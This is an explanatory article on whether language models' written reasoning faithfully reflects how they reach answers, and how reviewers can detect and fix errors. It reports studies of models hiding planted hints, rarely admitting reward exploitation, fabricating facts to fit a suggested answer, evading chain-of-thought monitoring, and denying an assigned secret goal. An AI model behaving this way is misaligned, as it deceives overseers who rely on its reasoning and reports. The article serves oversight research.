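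The argument matters less when the goal is only to check whether an answer is right. If every fact in a trace is true, every step follows and the answer is the last step, the answer is right, however the model found it. Mathematicians likewise check proofs without knowing how they were found. But an overseer who wants to know why an answer is wrong, or whether the model will repeat the mistake elsewhere, needs faithful reasoning, meaning text that reflects the computation behind the answer.

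The first premise is true of someone who only reads the model's reasoning trace. An overseer can also ask the model related questions, and a developer can edit the trace or inspect the model's activations. Researchers have used all these methods to test the second premise.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be causally relevant, and the answer must depend on them. The trace must also be sound, and it must be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause of the answer. Each of the main tests covers only part of this standard.

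| Test | What the experimenter does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a clue to the prompt that changes the answer | Whether the trace discloses a known cause |
| Edited trace | Cuts, alters or replaces written steps | Whether the answer depends on the text |
| Circuit tracing and patching | Follows or replaces internal activations | Which computation produced the answer |

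### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the hint test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. The result is a disclosure rate:

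disclosure rate = traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint changed

Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so a detailed trace does not necessarily disclose what influenced the answer. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

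Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers define disclosure. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

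Users who see only the final reply learn even less. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the replies.

A trace that omits the hint may still have shaped the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by taking traces that failed the hint test and replacing each one with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the trace, even though the trace was incomplete. But if the omitted hint made the answer wrong, an overseer who reads the trace still won't see the cause of the error.

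Some of the missing information is available before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that probes applied before the trace began matched a language model that read the whole trace at predicting the use of a hint.

### Contradictions without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten responses to each question.

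One pair of questions is about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" before it came up with a reason.

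By a fairly strict definition, 13.5% of GPT-4o mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so most reasoning on these questions was consistent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated search that finds more varied cases of unfaithful reasoning, including traces that omit important parts of a decision.

These contradictions make it harder to attribute an error to missing knowledge. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the model changed a fact between the two questions, for example by giving the same film two release dates, but kept the same kind of argument. In another 18%, it kept its facts and changed the argument. The new wording could have caused a failure of recall, or the model could have chosen the false date to fit an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues haven't established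 the cause, but they favour the second explanation, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. Either way, a correct date in the reversed question shows that the model could produce the fact.

When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the unfaithful share rose slightly. The model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit, but at the higher one it more often made up reasons for a yes or no, much as the models in Zhao and colleagues' tests attempted more questions they couldn't answer.

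### Editing the written steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether answers depend on the text at all. They cut a 175-billion-parameter model's traces short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Their score is roughly

dependence = 1 − average share of edited traces that lead to the original answer

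A score of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

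The model depended on its written reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without reasoning, and hardly at all on easy science questions, where it already had the answer. Larger models generally depended on their reasoning less. On addition problems, models depended on it more when the sums were harder.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, which they took as evidence that the model was not using the extra text for hidden computation. That conclusion no longer holds for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more factual questions correctly after the repeated phrase "Let me think."

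Editing the written reasoning can give ambiguous results. If a model keeps its answer after a mistake is inserted, it may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. If it changes its answer, it may only be responding to an inconsistency the experimenter created. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed the model's activations instead of the text. Their prompts listed facts about made-up words, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result. The researchers left a step's written result unchanged but replaced its activations with those from a run where that step had a different result. They then checked whether the final answer changed to the one implied by the different result.

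Patching a written step changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when the researchers edited the text. They conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness. Part of the gap may come from the method, because even patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its written steps less as the chains grew, and the rate fell from 68% for two links to 30% for six. Harder problems therefore don't guarantee faithful reasoning in a weak model. The experiment covers only runs that ended in a right answer.

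### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once:

- One path worked with approximate sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92.
- The other worked with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Claude combined the results of separate calculations to add two numbers and get 95. But when researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately developed its own way of adding.

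This example shows that a model's description of its method can be wrong even when its answer is right. The example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because Claude explained its method after answering, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

In another of Anthropic's examples, the reasoning comes before the answer. The researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had got 4 as the final result. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, Claude calculated the root, and a different suggested answer did not change its result.

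The same thing could happen with the hafnium question. If a user suggests that the answer is 22, the model might write that hafnium's atomic number is 74 in order to reach that answer. A reviewer would see an ordinary knowledge error, although the model could have produced 72 if nobody had suggested an answer.

### When the answer takes shape in the text

There is good evidence that models compute the answers to multi-step problems as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained probes to read the value of each letter from the activations at every position in the text.

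Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe identified A only 18% of the time, but accuracy rose to at least 97% once the model was writing. For B, which takes only one addition, accuracy was already about 50% beforehand. All nine models tested showed much the same pattern. Patching activations in Qwen2.5-7B also gave causal evidence. Changing those in the chain of thought changed the final answer, while changing those in the problem statement had little effect. Each result depended mostly on the last line that contained the values it needed.

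When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, probes had often detected the right one earlier. The written reasoning in these cases correctly shows where the answer went wrong, but not that the model had briefly represented the right value.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared recall with harder reasoning in much larger models. The team trained probes to predict a reasoning model's final choice from its activations partway through a trace. A separate model read the same partial trace and judged whether the text had settled on an answer. The table shows the difference between the rates at which the two methods' accuracy rose along the trace, where 0 means the rates were equal.

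| Model | MMLU, mostly recall | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On MMLU, the probes could often predict the model's choice near the start of its reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the model's choice with over 90% confidence from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the text reader improved at more similar rates.

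Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern "performative", but a model that settles on an answer early has not necessarily given a false reason for it. It may have been trained to write at length. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty as well as in how much recall they need, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recall.

Backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as common per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout. They are therefore some evidence that the model is uncertain about a question, but they did not reliably coincide with changes in its internal answer.

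Models struggle to evade monitoring when they need a chain of thought, according to a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues that Boppana and colleagues cite. Greenblatt's tests suggest why, since even Gemini 3 Pro usually failed to link three facts without written steps.

### Where influence fades along a trace

Some steps in a trace may matter more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, deleted everything after it and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If m is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, then

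drop = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupted) / |m_clean|

The drop is 75% if the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 and −25% if it grows from 4 to 5. A negative drop means the corrupted trace increased the model's confidence in the right answer.

The researchers call the step with the largest drop the "reasoning horizon" and report that it usually comes 70–85% of the way through a trace. Later steps had much less influence.

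| Task | Total steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 8 | Step 6 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | Step 11 | Step 11 | Step 9 |
| Logic (PrOntoQA) | 16 | Step 16 | Step 16 | Step 11 |

The table's values vary more than the reported range suggests. The largest drop comes between 63% and 100% of the way through. For two models on logic, it comes at the last step, so there are no later steps where decay could appear.

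The meaning of the decay is also unclear. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop at a late step may only show that the earlier steps were already enough. Once a model has written "5184", it might add the digits correctly without writing the sum. The last line would then have little influence, but the answer would still depend on the written square. The study used small models and 100 examples per task, so this evidence doesn't justify a reviewer skipping the last quarter of a trace.

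The differences between tasks are clearer. Corrupting a step in school maths produced an average drop of 96–97% for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5% for Gemma. On logic, Gemma's average was −52.5%, although it got 99% of the questions right. Gemma evidently didn't get those answers from its written steps, so a model's faithfulness on one task doesn't guarantee its faithfulness on another.

### Three ways that text and answer can come apart

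Whether a trace helps an overseer find an error depends on how the text relates to the answer.

| Case | Hafnium example | What could reveal it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is visible in the text | The model writes 5284 for the square of 72 and answers 19 | Redoing the step, or a step scorer | The model's stated confidence |
| The error is hidden behind text that looks sound | A user suggests 22, and the model writes 74 to reach it | Asking again without the suggestion, or tracing the computation | Checking that each line follows from the last |
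| The text is flawed but the answer is right | The model writes 5814 for the square and answers 18 | Redoing the step, or a step scorer | An answer key |

In the hidden case, looking up the atomic number would show that 74 is wrong but not why the model wrote it. If the model gives 72 when asked again without the suggestion, it had the fact. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this kind of trace post-hoc reasoning, because the model writes the steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. The paper distinguishes this from spurious reasoning, whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

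Arcuschin and colleagues found examples of the third case among correct answers to Putnam competition problems. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, tried one combination for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but one failed combination is not enough to rule out even n = 2.

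Claude did not acknowledge that the deduction was invalid when it wrote the step, but the same model recognised the flaw when the researchers showed it the step in a separate conversation. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

### Why recall leaves so little to read

A model can often recall a fact in a single pass through its layers, without writing any intermediate results. The sentence "Hafnium's atomic number is 74" looks the same whether the model has stored that number firmly or is guessing. Known-entity features may give some sign of the difference, but they are in the model's activations, not in the text.

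A model can't do a long calculation in one forward pass, so it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can check. This would explain why the written reasoning was more informative on Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems and on graduate-level science questions than on MMLU.

Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer depends on whether the model needed the text to get there. This doesn't exactly match the division between knowledge and reasoning, since Claude added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to list the kings of Nepal to recall the tenth. More capable models can do more without written reasoning.

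A trace therefore gives an overseer better evidence about long reasoning than about single facts. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that traces are more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. A bad step gives reason to doubt the answer even if the trace is unfaithful, because the trace no longer supports that answer. But a trace with no bad step, like the one that ends in 22, can still rest on a false fact.

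## How a reviewer should respond to each kind of uncertainty

A reviewer who doubts an answer can look up its facts, have someone redo its reasoning, do both, or let it stand. The reviewer rarely knows for certain what caused an error, but a rough idea is often enough to choose the check most likely to fix the answer and to judge whether that check is worth doing.

### Which remedy repairs which error

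When a fact is missing or false, the reviewer can check a reference work or ask an expert, preferably with a narrow question. A chemist can answer "What is hafnium's atomic number?" in a second, but would also have to do the arithmetic to answer "Is 22 right?"

When the reasoning is faulty, someone has to rework the problem using a method that is unlikely to repeat the mistake. For example, a line of code will square 72 correctly every time. If no program can solve the problem, a person or a different model can start from the same facts without seeing the first attempt, since models often approve their own mistakes. In mathematics, the strictest option is a formal proof.

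An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of remedy matters. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 150 from knowledge errors and 150 from reasoning errors. Lookup repairs 80% of the knowledge errors and 10% of the reasoning errors. Recomputation repairs 10% of the knowledge errors and 60% of the reasoning errors. Neither remedy makes a right answer wrong.

| Remedy applied to every answer | Knowledge errors left | Reasoning errors left | Share of answers wrong |
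|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 30% |
| Lookup | 30 | 135 | 16.5% |
| Recomputation | 135 | 60 | 19.5% |
| The right one for each cause | 30 | 60 | 9% |
| Both | 27 | 54 | 8.1% |

Looking up a fact also fixes a few reasoning errors, because the model works through the problem again and may avoid its earlier mistake. Retrying the reasoning fixes a few knowledge errors too, since the model sometimes produces the missing fact on a new attempt.

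### How accurate attribution has to be

The 9% in the table requires a perfect diagnosis of every error. If the diagnosis is right with probability a, whichever the cause, the share of answers still wrong is

0.15 × [0.2a + 0.9(1 − a)] + 0.15 × [0.4a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.27 − 0.18a

When the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, 12.6% of answers are still wrong, so the reviewer gets only about half of the improvement that a perfect diagnosis would give over always using lookup. When it is right 50% of the time, 18% of answers are wrong, which is worse than ignoring the diagnosis and always using lookup. The diagnosis has to be right more than 58% of the time to be worth following.

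A reviewer can use the same numbers to choose between lookup and recomputation for a single answer. Let q be the probability that an error, if there is one, comes from missing knowledge. Lookup then repairs the error with probability 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), and recomputation with probability 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q). Lookup is better when q is above 5/12, or about 42%. The choice can depend on the subject. In Sun and colleagues' labelled solutions, the share of errors due to false outside knowledge was just above that threshold in biology and far below it in chemistry.

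It is unclear whether any current method passes the 58% mark, because researchers have rarely tested these methods on errors with known causes, and UA-Bench doesn't separate the two causes.

### When to apply both remedies

If the two remedies work independently, applying both leaves 8.1% of answers wrong, slightly fewer than perfect attribution does. So in this example, attribution is useful mainly because it saves work.

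Suppose each remedy costs $20 per answer and each remaining error costs $1,000. Adding the second remedy to all 1,000 answers costs $20,000. The second remedy removes 45 more errors, worth $45,000, if the diagnosis is 80% accurate, but only 9 more, worth $9,000, if the diagnosis is perfect. At these prices, the reviewer should apply both remedies unless the diagnosis is right more than about 94% of the time.

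Applying both remedies is harder to justify if they sometimes spoil right answers. If each one spoiled 2% of the 700 right answers, applying both would leave about 10.9% wrong, compared with 10.4% for the correctly matched remedy. Detecting likely errors also matters, because some answers don't need a remedy. With q at 50%, a $20 lookup isn't worth it if an answer has less than about a 4% chance of being wrong.

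### What human readers miss

A reviewer who relies on reading the trace may not suspect an error. Park, Deng and colleagues studied this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each person read one trace in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some traces were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or made up a detail. Readers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

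| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, almost as high as readers of sound traces did, while those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99.

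When a step was missing, 35–42% of all readers (depending on whether the verdict was right) overlooked the gap and reported high agreement or trust. For contradictions and made-up details, the range was 9–14%. But the paper also gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0% for what seems to be the same measure, and doesn't explain the difference. By this second set of figures, 39–47% of readers who missed an error relied on the model, a fairly similar rate for all three types. Missing steps would then be more dangerous mainly because people overlook them more often.

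Readers also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 31% noticed a missing step, compared with 48% when it did not. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors (41%, compared with 50% for hedged wording) but hardly changed their trust. These were moral questions, where readers had no answer key and might reasonably have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. People may do better when checking a calculation.

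A model checking the reasoning caught more missing steps when it was told what to look for. It caught 31% when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three error types. In both cases it raised false alarms on 20% of sound traces. When the researchers told it to look especially for missing premises, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Park and colleagues did not test whether similar instructions help people, but a reviewer could try listing the facts and steps an answer requires before reading the trace, to make gaps easier to notice.

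### What a proof checker settles

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions and axioms, however confident the wording. It can confirm that the digits of 72 squared add up to 18, and that if an element has atomic number 74, the digits of that number's square add up to 22. A formal proof therefore rules out a reasoning error between the premises and the conclusion, but a reviewer still has to look up whether hafnium's atomic number is 72 or 74.

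A checked proof may also be one that nobody yet understands. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three results that mathematicians proved with AI, all with Lean proofs, in order of how well people have digested them:

- Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. They also wrote a version for people to read.
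- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. The general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs a proper write-up.
- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are still working out its strategy.

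A reviewer who only wants to know whether such a theorem is true can let Lean check the proof and read just the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. That reading matters because different theorems can have similar descriptions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's earlier proof established statements C and D of the official prize problem, starting from a fluid at rest. Those statements allow an outside force, which a fluid at rest needs to start moving, while Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem has no outside force.

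It can be hard to see whether a formal statement matches theintended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible ways to write in Lean the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its maximum. Only one is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false. The third says only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is true of any function because x can be y. Lean would accept a proof of the third version, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of the original theorem.

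In the paper's pilot study, a leading translation system changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it formalized from graduate-level analysis. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a project that rejected 60.7% of machine-written statements after checking their meaning, although all were valid Lean. Software engineers have the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification repeatedly to match what they wanted the software to do.

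*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions meant to stop a model from changing a theorem to make it easier to prove. The model must not weaken the claim, add assumptions or build the conclusion into a definition. Under these instructions, a model that gets stuck should leave the step open with Lean's placeholder, "sorry", because an acknowledged gap is better than a proof of a theorem that misrepresents the original claim.

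### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

Much reasoning is too informal for Lean and too long for a person to check. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and narrow their dispute until a human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large software change. One model says a function returns the wrong value, the other cites the documentation of a code library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, so the judge has to check only the version.

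This works only if the honest model can find the weak point. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, so in the terms used for errors in a trace, they have detected the error but not localised it.

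The judge can't just believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA trick itself would fool a judge, but for every physics question they studied, they could build a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

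### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the doubter doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high, and the debate continues from there. In the last round, a human judges a small claim, and the prover earns

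direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the truth is 1 or 0. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, based on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next.

Suppose the prover divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not in it. The estimator knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but not which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says the estimate for that range's claim is "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To do better than that, the prover would have to know something about where the factor is.

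Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover, using a limited amount of extra computation. For an honest prover to win, two further assumptions must hold. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its subclaims add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion:

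if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε

where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a quarter of those studies is enough to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. A 100-step proof that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 100. An estimator could defeat such a proof, even a correct one, by casting a little doubt on every step. The method therefore rejects some sound arguments, though unstable arguments don't help a dishonest prover. The researchers suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

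These results are theoretical. They guarantee that the judge's rewards favour right answers on average, but the judge can still be wrong about individual questions. They also assume that the human's final judgement is correct. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and fixed.

When a model reports that one of ten steps is wrong but doesn't identify which one, a reviewer has reason to ask for a different kind of argument, such as the quick test for RSA-2048, instead of rereading the same steps.

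### Training models to admit errors

Such reports are useful only if models give them honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a false one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

The researchers tested whether this honesty would carry over to more serious matters. They gave the model a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told it not to reveal that goal. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having one. Afterwards it nearly always admitted it, and rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have, which raised its F1 score from 0 to 0.98. The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them,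 from 72% of the time to 61%.

Another of their experiments concerns errors that a model hasn't noticed. The researchers collected very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests it believed that answer. They then trained it to call those answers false, which was accurate, but most of the honesty about secret goals no longer carried over. When they instead trained the model to call the same wrong answers true, in line with its apparent belief, much of that honesty returned.

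The training therefore seems to teach models to report what they believe, and such reports can't reveal errors the models haven't detected. A model that has stored hafnium's atomic number as 74 instead of 72 can honestly report that its answer was true.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reviewer in a small add-on to the model. The add-on is inactive while the main model writes its answer, so training the reviewer can't make the answers worse. The paper also describes OpenAI's work on confessions, which rewards a model for confessing honestly, separately from how well it did the task. Both approaches make it easier for a model to report an error it knows about, but neither gives it the facts it lacks.

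Asking a model to admit errors might still expose some unnoticed reasoning errors, because the question, like the word "Wait" in Tsui's tests, can prompt it to recheck its work. Li and colleagues trained on simple factual questions, so their results don't show whether such a request would lead a model to redo its arithmetic.

Suppose the model in the invented example detects 60 of its 300 wrong answers and flags all 60. The reviewer can correct those first, but 240 of the other 940 answers, or about 26%, are still wrong, so a missing flag is not a good reason to skip the lookup.
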